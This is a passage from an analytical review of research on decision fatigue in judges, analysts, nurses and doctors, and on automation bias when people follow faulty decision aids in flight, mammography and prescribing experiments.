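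Rejecting a request leaves the prisoner's situation as it is, so the researchers treated rejection as the default. They also thought it was the easier ruling, because favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words on average, against 47). Nearly half of the rejections only postponed the matter, typically for about a month. When the researchers analysed the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. They took this as a hint that judges tire from deciding rather than from the passing of time, but the two measures were so closely correlated (0.72) that it is hard to separate them. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not measured the judges' mental resources directly.

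The result indicates fatigue only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disagreed. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days, and interviewed three attorneys, a parole judge and five prison and court staff. They learned from the interviews that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last within a session. In their data, these prisoners accounted for about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer.

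These figures can explain only part of the decline. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer went first and every prisoner without one went last, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, much less than the observed fall from 65% to almost zero. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account, but they did not report whether it was still as steep.

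A second objection concerns the timing of the breaks. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who decides without errors or bias, hears cases in random order and keeps to a rough time limit for each session. The judge postpones the next case if it looks too long to finish before the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge is more likely to postpone cases that will end in the prisoner's favour.

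With 15 minutes left, Glöckner's simulated judge would start almost any case. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. About 36% of the real rulings were favourable, so out of 100 typical cases, roughly 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable ones would fit into the last 5 minutes. Prisoners would win only 13% of the cases the judge could still hear. The postponed cases go to the front of the next session and raise the success rate there. Although the simulation included no fatigue, its curve resembled the real one in both shape and size.

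The simulation's weak point is its assumption that the judge can guess how long a case will take before hearing it. Glöckner thinks surface features, such as the amount of paper in the file or the presence of a lawyer, might be enough for a rough guess. When he removed this foresight, the decline disappeared. A weaker decline of roughly 15% returned if he also left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and let each ruling slightly resemble the previous one. Sensible planning could therefore produce most of the pattern, but only if judges had some idea of which cases would be long. The simulation doesn't show that the judges actually planned this way.

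Glöckner also calculated that a drop from 65% to 5% corresponds to a Cohen's d of 1.96. Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Daniël Lakens argues in Nautilus that researchers should dismiss the finding, because no psychological mechanism could have an effect that large. That may go too far, since a morning of real hearings could tire people more than any laboratory task. But with two ordinary explanations available, the size of the effect makes it more likely that scheduling produced a good part of it. Later research on courts has found less dramatic results. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) summarises an analysis of 39,157 cases in which fatigue had small and inconsistent effects on pretrial release decisions.

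Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, describes how writers on AI in law also cite the parole study's "hungry judges" to defend automated decision aids against concerns about bias. He objects that the effect is doubtful. The argument has a problem even if the effect is real, because judges who fall back on the easiest ruling when tired may simply accept what an aid recommends.

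### Analysts, lenders and nurses

David Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) found that financial analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate as the number an analyst had already issued that day increased. Analysts also relied more on shortcuts, such as giving a round number, staying close to the consensus of other analysts or reissuing their own earlier forecast, much as people keep a default.

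Analysts, however, choose the order of their forecasts. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a separate analysis of 605,835 forecasts, in which analysts issued forecasts for important firms earlier in the day. The explanation given is that analysts want to avoid making their most important forecasts when they are tired. Late forecasts therefore tend to concern firms that matter less to the analyst, who may put less work into them for that reason. Researchers can adjust for a firm's importance only as far as they can measure it.

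*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, which attributes poor risk decisions by bank credit officers to fatigue, is less open to this objection. An electronic workflow system set the order of the loan applications, and the officers had no influence over it. The researchers also tested whether the time of day predicted repayment, since a link would have suggested that riskier applications arrived at particular hours.

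Telephone helplines have a similar advantage, because nurses take calls as they come in. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), Julia Allan and colleagues analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on NHS 24, the Scottish medical helpline. A nurse can arrange for a caller to see another health professional the same day, which is the safest decision for the caller but the least efficient. The odds of this decision rose by 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.8) with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 49% on average from one break to the next. If nurses referred half of their callers straight after a break, they would refer about 60% just before the next one.

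The same study found no significant effect of the number of calls taken or hours worked since the start of the shift. This fits poorly with the common view that people tire steadily over a day. If fatigue explains the result, a short rest must remove nearly all of the fatigue, and a pharmacist who takes regular breaks should be about as careful in the last hour as in the first.

### A test planned in advance

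Most of these studies looked for patterns in existing records, which gives researchers many ways to find an effect. They can choose which decisions to analyse, how to measure fatigue and, after seeing the results, which option to call the easy one. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to remove this freedom with a registered report, in which a journal reviews and accepts the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers obtain the data.

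The study used data from 1177, a Swedish telephone service whose specialist nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The researchers explored 203,100 older judgments to find fair comparisons between tired and rested nurses. They settled on their rules before obtaining new data on 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

The new data could mislead in the same way as the older data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. The rise could reflect growing caution in tired nurses, but callers at night may also have different problems from callers in the morning, partly because their local clinics are closed. Andersson and colleagues therefore gave the time-of-day pattern little weight.

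They derived their predictions from rational inattention theory, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. In a standard form of the theory, the probability that someone chooses option *a* in a particular case is:

P(a) = q(a) × exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ_b q(b) × exp(v(b)/λ)

Here q(a) is how often the person chooses *a* overall, v(a) is how good that choice would be in this case, and λ is the cost of information. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options. Suppose a nurse tells 80% of callers with a certain complaint to wait and rates 20% as urgent. The present caller really is urgent, so the urgent rating is worth 2 and the advice to wait is worth 0. If λ is 0.5, the nurse gives the right rating 93% of the time. If fatigue doubles λ to 1, the figure drops to 65%, because the nurse asks less and relies more on the usual answer. (The example keeps the nurse's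 overall habits fixed, whereas in the full theory they would shift too.)

The first hypothesis was that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of call. The second was that they would give higher urgency ratings on average, because a high rating is a safe choice when ruling out a serious condition would take more questions.

Andersson and colleagues tested both hypotheses in two situations. They compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just begun an afternoon shift, while both groups took calls from the same queue on weekday afternoons. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the second had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about 4. They also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, in periods when nurses had worked with almost no pauses.

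| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Difference for the more tired nurses | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift and start of shift | Chose their usual rating | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 |
| End of shift and start of shift | Urgency rating | 9,648 | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 |
| Before a break and after it | Chose their usual rating | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 |
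| Before a break and after it | Urgency rating | 3,794 | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

An odds ratio of 1 or a d of 0 would mean no difference. The tests used a small part of the 231,076 calls, since most fitted neither comparison. The results supported neither hypothesis, and the estimates for the period before a break were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Tired nurses consulted colleagues or outside experts about as often as rested ones. Call lengths differed slightly, but in opposite directions in the two comparisons.

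The researchers designed the study to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, or a d of 0.20. They chose this target by halving the effect in an earlier study of an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift. All four intervals exclude an effect as large as the target but not a small one. If rested nurses gave their usual rating to 50% of callers, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise the figure to 60%, and the highest value in the table, 1.20, would raise it to about 55%.

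The Scottish result, a 49% increase in the odds between breaks, is almost exactly the size that the Swedish study could detect. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they measured different decisions, and a shift towards same-day referrals might not appear in an average of five urgency levels. Still, the work was similar, and the Swedish result deserves more weight because Andersson and colleagues committed to their predictions in advance.

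The researchers' Bayes factors overstate the evidence against decision fatigue. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and in every test the data were more than 22 times as likely under "no effect" as under decision fatigue. But that ratio depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis allows for. The researchers used a standard deviation of 10 for the possible effects, although the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. A hypothesis under which enormous effects are plausible predicts a small difference badly. For the urgency ratings at the end of a shift, a standard deviation of 0.3 would have made the data roughly as likely under fatigue as under no effect. The intervals in the table hardly depend on this choice and are a better guide.

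The study has other limits. The researchers did not ask nurses how tired they felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so they may have counted some paperwork as rest. The nurses also had a decision-support system that guided them through the caller's symptoms, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how they used it. Testing whether tired nurses relied on the system more would have been much closer to a test of automation bias than checking whether they gave their usual rating.

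### Which option is the easier one?

Medicine has more studies of decision fatigue than any other field, and their results are mixed. For their *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) screened 14,740 records and included 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. The quantitative studies tested for decision fatigue in diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment, and 45% of these tests showed a significant effect.

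If fatigue had no effect and nothing else interfered, only about 5% of tests should have come out significant, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation. But the Swedish time-of-day pattern would have counted as a significant result in a less careful study, and researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. On the other hand, some of the tests that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. A count of significant results therefore can't show whether the effect exists or how large it is. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

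The inconsistency matters most for the claim that people move towards the easier option. Later in the day, doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids in some studies, and their patients get fewer cancer screenings in others. Researchers have attributed both the increases and the decrease to fatigue. Each interpretation is reasonable by itself, because a prescription can end a consultation quickly and not mentioning screening avoids a conversation. But if either an increase or a decrease can count as the easier option, the claim is very hard to refute.

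Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, studied records of 2.0 million visits to 317 doctors at Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8:00 and 8.0% at 16:00. They sent 2.3% of patients to the emergency department at 8:00, 3.0% at noon, 2.4% at 13:00 and 3.0% at 16:00. The researchers also examined two outcomes that earlier work had linked to fatigue, antibiotics for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain, but neither showed a consistent trend over the day.

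Gutman and colleagues interpret the fall in sick leave and the rise in emergency referrals as a shift towards decisions that save effort and suit the organisation. Yet granting sick leave would often be the quicker way to satisfy a patient, and prescribing antibiotics is usually considered the easy choice for the same reason. Soldiers who wake up ill may also go to the clinic first thing in the morning. The records show that decisions vary with the hour, but not whether the doctors or the patients changed, because the hour was the study's only measure of fatigue.

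The evidence that people shift towards easier options is stronger where researchers could identify the easier option beforehand. In the experiments on suits and cars, the easier option was the default, and customers chose it more often after long lists. The analysts' round numbers and repeated forecasts also plainly take less work than new estimates. The Swedish nurses, however, had a clear personal default, their usual rating, and did not noticeably turn to it. One difference is that nurses must talk to the caller anyway, and by the end of the conversation the usual rating may save little effort. A pre-filled recommendation would save much more effort, but whether fatigue would have more effect there remains open.

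### Does a mental resource run out?

Ego depletion was originally a theory about self-control. Mark Muraven and Roy Baumeister compared self-control to a muscle that tires with use and recovers with rest, and later researchers extended the idea to making choices. In a typical experiment, one group does a demanding task and another group does an easier one. Both then do the same second task, and the theory predicts that the group that did the demanding task will do worse on it.

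Many early experiments reported such an effect, but large attempts to reproduce it have failed. Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis organised the first in 2016, in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people. Glöckner reports an effect size of d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) then tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found d = 0.06, again not significant. Vohs had helped propose that making choices depletes self-control, so it is hard to attribute the second failure to hostile experimenters.

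The failure to find depletion after short laboratory tasks removes much of the reason to explain the field results by a resource that runs down within a few decisions. That explanation was offered for the car buyers, who made one short series of choices without working an exhausting shift first. The laboratory results do not rule out fatigue after eight hours of work.

The parole data allow a more direct test of the theory. If granting parole takes more mental resources than denying it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next. *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019) found the opposite in the same 1,112 rulings. Each further case in a session lowered the odds of parole by about 34%, but each earlier grant in the session raised them by about 43%. Danziger and colleagues had noticed that favourable rulings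 tended to follow one another, and had used this to argue that judges were not filling a daily quota, but they did not discuss what it meant for depletion.

If some judges' approval rates fall faster than others', this test can show a link between past and present grants even where none exists, because it treats all judges alike. When Daljord and colleagues estimated the pattern separately for each judge, the link was weaker on average. Two of the eight judges' rulings clearly contradicted the theory, one judge's showed a pattern that might fit all of its predictions, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. The researchers also assumed that the cases came in random order. If boards hear one prison's cases together, similar cases may follow one another, which could also create runs of favourable rulings. So the rulings give the depletion theory little support, even if fatigue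 caused the decline within each session.

Choudhury and Saravanan note that theorists have moved from the idea of a drained resource towards explanations based on motivation and attention, such as the opportunity-cost model of Kurzban and colleagues. That model can also accommodate the effect of a break without assuming that a resource is refilled.

If a resource has run out, a pharmacist at the end of a long day is less able to check the aid's advice, and only rest will help. If motivation has fallen instead, the pharmacist can still check the advice and will do so when a prescription seems important enough.

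## Experiments on automation bias and mental load

The field studies of decision fatigue observed people after many decisions, but none measured what people did when a decision aid gave wrong advice. In experiments on automation bias, researchers make an aid fail at chosen moments and count how many people notice. The sessions are usually short, so they reveal little about how someone handles the 180th prescription of the day. The experiments are better suited to testing premises 3 and 4, and the claim in premise 2 that mental load pushes people to simpler rules.

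### Students with an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to complete eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each on a desktop computer. Half of the students had an automated aid and half did not. All of them had to do three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also watched four gauges and pressed a button when one entered its red zone, and they pressed another button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The aid announced the gauge and map events and displayed an instruction.

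The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same 6 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauge or map that contradicted it was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

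Both groups had the same three tasks, so load alone cannot explain why one group missed so many more events. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Students without the aid responded correctly to only about 82% of the 88 ordinary events, yet they noticed 97% of the 6 used for the comparison. Skitka counted any response to those 6, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, which may partly explain the higher figure. Even if students without the aid had missed 18% of the events, their miss rate would have been less than half the rate with the aid.

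Students who had the aid still did better overall, getting 88.7 of the 100 events right on average compared with 83.7 for those without it, because the aid helped more on the ordinary events than it hurt on the others.

### Pilots and mammogram readers

Professionals also make these errors, although some of the best-known figures come from very small groups. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, put airline crews in a flight simulator and gave them conflicting signs about which of two engines was more seriously damaged. An electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong one. Of the crews using it, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist. The study had only twelve crews and three kinds of checklist, so if the groups were equal, the figures represent three crews out of four and one out of four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least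 that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

The 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots, who missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. No group flew without automation, so it is unclear how many of these events pilots would have missed anyway.

The same pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who encountered it shut the engine down, although the other instruments did not confirm a fire. Afterwards, 67% remembered at least one sign of fire that had not been there. A pilot who had skipped the check would have no obvious reason to remember its result. The alert may have changed what the pilots thought they saw, or they may have filled in the missing evidence later, when the researchers asked about the shutdown.

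Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, compared 20 trained readers who had software that marks suspicious areas with 19 who read the same mammograms without it. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Readers with the software detected about a fifth of the cancers it had left unmarked, while readers without it detected nearly half.

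Differences in skill may explain some of this gap, since the two groups were different people. The extra work of dismissing harmless marks, which Alberdi and colleagues discussed in their later paper, may also have contributed. But the readers had no second task, so people can miss what an aid fails to flag even when they are doing nothing else.

### Three tasks and a predictable aid

The experiments so far compared people with and without an aid, or recorded errors at a single level of workload. Testing whether workload matters requires varying it, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, using another desktop flight simulation. Participants steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that corrected engine malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, they had to notice and deal with it themselves.

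For some participants, the automation corrected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. In a second experiment, new participants supervised only the engine system, with no steering or fuel to manage.

| Participants' work | Failures detected when reliability was constant | Failures detected when reliability varied |
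|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | 33% | 82% |
| Supervising the automation only | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Participants missed most failures only when they had other work and the automation was predictable. Those who did the same three tasks with the variable system detected 82% of failures, and those who had a constant system but no other work detected nearly all of them.

This finding supports the claim about load in premise 2, but effort alone does not easily explain it, because looking at the engine display takes the same effort whether the automation's reliability is constant or variable. Other work gave people a reason to look less often, but how much less depended on what they had learned about the automation. In the constant condition, the gap emerged after about 20 minutes, which is consistent with learning. Looking less often at a system that has behaved predictably may even be a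 reasonable use of limited attention.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Only 40 people took part in the two experiments, and the effect of load comes from comparing one experiment with the other. The study also measured complacency, not whether people accept a wrong recommendation.

Many aids fail much less often than this one. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks, and more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Fatigue could explain the decline over the session, but so could growing confidence in the automation after 20 minutes without a failure. Each participant encountered only one failure, so the experiment could not separate the two causes by tracking how an individual's detection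 changed.

### Prescribing with wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues varied both the decision aid and the mental load, and found no sign that load made automation bias worse. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient.

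For three patients, the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the rest, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check with the reference.

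Each group of three contained a simple case, a simple case with an interruption, and a complex case. Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of relevant information, including the medicines. Complex cases had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. During an interruption, students had to find three facts, hold them in memory and use them to calculate a dose.

| Case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed it, correct alerts | Missed it, wrong alerts | Increase from wrong alerts, in percentage points | Left out the safe medicine after a false alert |
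|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 33.3 | 69.2% |
| Simple with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 24.5 | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 26.7 | 64.2% |

The fifth column matters most for premise 2. If load makes people depend more on an aid, wrong alerts should do more harm in the interrupted and complex cases than in the simple ones. But the increase in missed errors was slightly smaller in those cases, and Lyell and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity or interruptions on either kind of error when the aid was faulty.

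The results call for caution, partly because complexity barely changed the rate of missed errors even when there were no alerts. The complex cases may not have been different enough from the simple ones. The interruptions may also have been too mild, because a half-finished order stayed on the screen and showed students where to resume. Students had no deadline and none of the competing work of a hospital ward. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a difference of at least 25 percentage points between wrong alerts and no alerts, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect of load.

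Students may have made so many commission errors partly because disagreeing with the alert took more effort. They could remove the medicine without explanation but had to give a reason for overriding the alert. Without alerts, students left out the same kind of safe medicine in 3% to 13% of cases, so the false alerts caused most of the errors that followed them. The experiment does not show how many students believed the alert and how many wanted to avoid writing an explanation.

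### Students who missed errors experienced less load

*The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) reports how much mental load students experienced in the same experiment. Students found the complex cases significantly more demanding than the simple ones, but complexity did not affect their errors. Students who missed a dangerous medicine experienced less load than those who caught it. Load did not differ between students who acted on a false alert and those who did not.

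If overloaded students missed more errors, we would expect the opposite. But the load a person experiences depends partly on how much work they choose to do. A student who approves eight medicines without opening a reference will find even a complex case fairly easy. The lower load may therefore result from not checking, which fits the idea that people accept advice to save effort. A better test of whether load causes people to miss errors would give them a separate task that they cannot skip, and vary its difficulty.

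The simulated system also recorded which drug references students opened and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used these records to study how much students checked, excluding the interrupted cases. Students who opened any reference spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct. They were also less likely to open the reference for the dangerous medicine when the system had failed to flag it than when there were no alerts at all. The researchers balanced and randomised the cases, so this is good evidence that the alerts reduced checking.

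It is less certain that reduced checking caused the errors. Students who avoided errors spent more of their time on the references, but they may also have known more about medicines, and so what to look up.

Complexity did reduce one measure of checking. Students who opened references spent 34% of their time on them in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds, so these students spent roughly a minute on references either way. Simple cases had three medicines to prescribe and complex cases had eight, so the time spent on references fell from about 18 seconds per medicine to about 8. These estimates are rough because they combine medians with averages from a smaller set of cases.

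The researchers were puzzled that students spent less time checking in complex cases but did not make more errors. One possible explanation is that students were about as likely to open the reference that mattered in complex cases as in simple ones. They may have saved time by checking safe medicines less.

### Advice that is hard to check

The flight simulations and the prescribing experiment may differ because of the kind of work. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) is a systematic review that compared the two fields. It found 890 papers and included 40, of which only 6 were about healthcare. To qualify, a study had to use a task that participants could do by hand, with advice they could check.

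Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task, although researchers in aviation and similar fields had generally held that it occurs only when people have several. In these single tasks, people were usually diagnosing a problem instead of monitoring a system, and the automation's output was hard to check. The mammogram study fits this description, because checking an unmarked image means searching all of it for something that may not be there. In Skitka's simulation, students could check the automation by looking at a gauge, but they also had to manage a joystick.

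On this view, checking is burdensome in both situations, because of other work in one and the effort of the check itself in the other. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to depend on the load people experience in a decision task, whether or not they have other tasks. This fits premise 3 well, because someone with nothing else to do may still accept a recommendation that would take an hour to verify.

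The studies in the review differed in how difficult checking was, but also in their participants, their equipment and the reliability of the automation. Few reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a group without automation. The link between hard checks and automation bias is therefore a pattern across separate studies, and none of the flight simulations tested it directly.

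The prescribing experiment is the closest to a direct test, and it did not find a link between mental load and automation bias. If any two pieces of information about a patient might interact, 6 pieces form 15 possible pairs, while 17 pieces form 136. Checking everything in a complex case would therefore be much more work, yet wrong alerts did no more harm in complex cases than in simple ones. But a student could catch the error in either kind of case by carefully reading one reference, so the extra medicines did not necessarily make the error harder to catch. A better experiment would keep the number of medicines the same and vary how hard it is to find and understand the information that reveals the error.

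### Failing to look and failing to notice

The least-effort explanation is that people accept advice because checking it takes work. Another possibility is that they look at the contrary evidence but fail to take it in. Records of what people looked at can help distinguish between the two.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in future air traffic management*, recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it. They may have chosen to skip a check to save effort, or other tasks may have drawn their attention away.

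People can look at a display and still miss a failure. In *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation*, Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) placed the display that participants had to monitor on top of their steering task. Participants no longer had to look away from the steering task to check the automation, but they still missed its failures, so the effort of moving their eyes cannot explain the misses. Interpreting the display still takes some effort, and a person can see a needle move without asking whether it has gone too far.

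In the 2019 analysis by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 46% of the medical students who received wrong alerts missed a dangerous medicine despite opening the reference that would have identified it. So did 35% of the students without alerts. Many students apparently could not find or interpret the relevant passage, with or without alerts. Only the 11-percentage-point difference is plausibly due to the faulty aid. Of the students who opened a reference that contradicted a false alert, 46% followed the alert anyway.

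Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues, whose work the 2019 paper discusses, suggest that an aid can lead people to put less mental effort into the information they look up. If they are right, failure of attention is partly a way of saving effort after a person has started to check. The two explanations would still differ on whether the person could have noticed the problem by trying harder. A pharmacist who skims a reference can read it again more carefully, but may be unable to take it in while following two conversations.

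### Belief in the aid

People might also follow a computer because they think it knows better than they do. If so, they would give its advice too much weight even after seeing contrary evidence, and making the check easier would help little. Skitka tested this in three further experiments, with 70, 69 and 61 students. Each student read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, then chose what to do under different combinations of stated reliability and risk. Both readings were on the page, so the students had nothing to look up.

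Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges, so a general preference for the computer would have produced a positive average. The averages were 0.01 for an aircraft with engine trouble, −0.01 for a car and 0.04 for a nuclear reactor, none of which differed meaningfully from zero. In the aircraft scenario, most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and the students showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people in her simulator probably made commission errors because they failed to check the gauges, since students who had seen both readings did not dismiss the gauges.

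In the aircraft scenario, some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer, which the averages don't show. The most common scores were −0.33 and 0.33, which mean following the computer in 6 and 12 of the 18 choices respectively. Skitka also measured personality, but a different trait predicted a preference for the computer in each experiment, and all the correlations were weak.

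These experiments support the least-effort explanation over belief in the aid, but they test belief only weakly because the students, unlike most users at work, knew exactly how reliable the computer was. The students also chose on paper, without the alarm or time pressure of a real emergency.

Skitka's simulator experiment gives more support to belief in the aid as an explanation. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid helped them respond accurately made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors. (Skitka describes this last result the other way round in her commentary, but the correlations in her report are negative.) But students generally underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.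 Exaggerated faith in its reliability therefore cannot be the main reason they followed it over gauges they knew were always right.

Students also tended to follow whichever source recommended action, which could be mistaken for trust in computers. In the reactor scenario, either the computer or the gauges recommended an emergency shutdown while the other indicated that nothing was wrong. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference for action was stronger when ignoring a real fault could have released radiation, and in the car scenario it disappeared when stopping the car would have been dangerous. Since an aid's false alarm usually recommends an action, some commission errors may come from a general wish to act on a warning.

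This cannot explain every commission error. In the prescribing experiment, false alerts had a large effect on students even though following them meant leaving out a medicine. Removing an order requires a click, but it leaves the patient without treatment, so it is not clearly the more active choice.

### Sharing the responsibility

People often put less work into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka describes, people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did when working alone. If people treat an aid as a kind of colleague, they may feel less responsible for finding problems themselves.

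In the simulator, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66, the largest correlation in the study). But the students gave these answers after the flights. Someone who had ignored the gauges for an hour might well say that the aid had taken over monitoring them, whatever the original reason.

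Skitka also compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments. One flew the aircraft, and the other worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Out of six chances to make each kind of error, crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Having a second person made no significant difference to either.

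A second person could help by noticing what the first misses, or do harm by making each person feel less responsible. These effects may have cancelled out, so the result does not refute the explanation based on responsibility, but it leaves the correlations as that explanation's main support in these experiments. Researchers can test the explanation more directly by making people answer for their decisions while keeping the work and the aid the same.

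### Which tests would separate the explanations

Least effort explains why students read references less when they had alerts, and why the preference for the computer disappeared once both readings were in view. It explains some of the simulator results less well. If students followed the aid to save attention for other work, they should have steered better than students without it, but Skitka found no significant difference in steering. The two groups also rated the work as equally difficult and reported the same effort. Students with the aid may have let their minds wander with any attention they saved, but then one might expect them to have found the work easier.

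Commission errors were also more common among students who found the tasks less difficult. This does not fit well with the claim that load causes errors, but these students, like the medical students, may have found the tasks easier because they skipped the checks.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not fit well | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effort | Students read references less when they had alerts | Students with an aid did not steer better | Make checking easier while keeping the aid's reliability the same |
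| Belief in the aid | Students who rated the aid more highly made more errors | Students showed no general preference for the computer when both readings were in view | Present identical advice as coming from a computer or another source |
| Shared responsibility | Students who felt less responsible made more errors | A second crew member made no difference | Vary who is answerable for the outcome |
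| Failure of attention | People missed failures on a display directly in front of them | People with three tasks detected most failures of a variable system | Ask what the other instruments showed immediately after the decision |

More than one explanation may be right, even for the same person. The experiment on constant reliability points to at least two causes, because people missed most failures only when they were busy and the automation had been predictable. Busy people could neglect a task because their attention is limited, and choose which one based on what their experience has led them to believe is safe.

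A single experiment could separate the explanations better by recording where people look, stopping the task as soon as they follow wrong advice, and asking them what the gauge that contradicted the advice had shown. Someone who never looked at the gauge may have been saving effort or leaving the job to the aid. Someone who looked and can report the reading correctly probably gave it too little weight, which would support the explanation that people believe the aid. Someone who looked but cannot report the reading did not take it in.

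The researchers could then raise the reward for a correct decision. If people start to notice the reading that contradicts the aid, they could have noticed it before and were saving effort. If they try harder and still miss it, limited attention is the better explanation. The researchers could also add a separate task that participants cannot neglect, to test whether the explanation changes under load.

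The same experiment could test repetition by giving participants equally difficult wrong advice early and late in a full working day. The aid's record of reliability would need to be the same before both tests, and participants would need to know it from the start, so that they did not learn to trust the aid more during the day. The experiments described here did not do this, so they do not show whether having already made 180 decisions makes a pharmacist more likely to accept wrong advice.

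## When it is reasonable not to check

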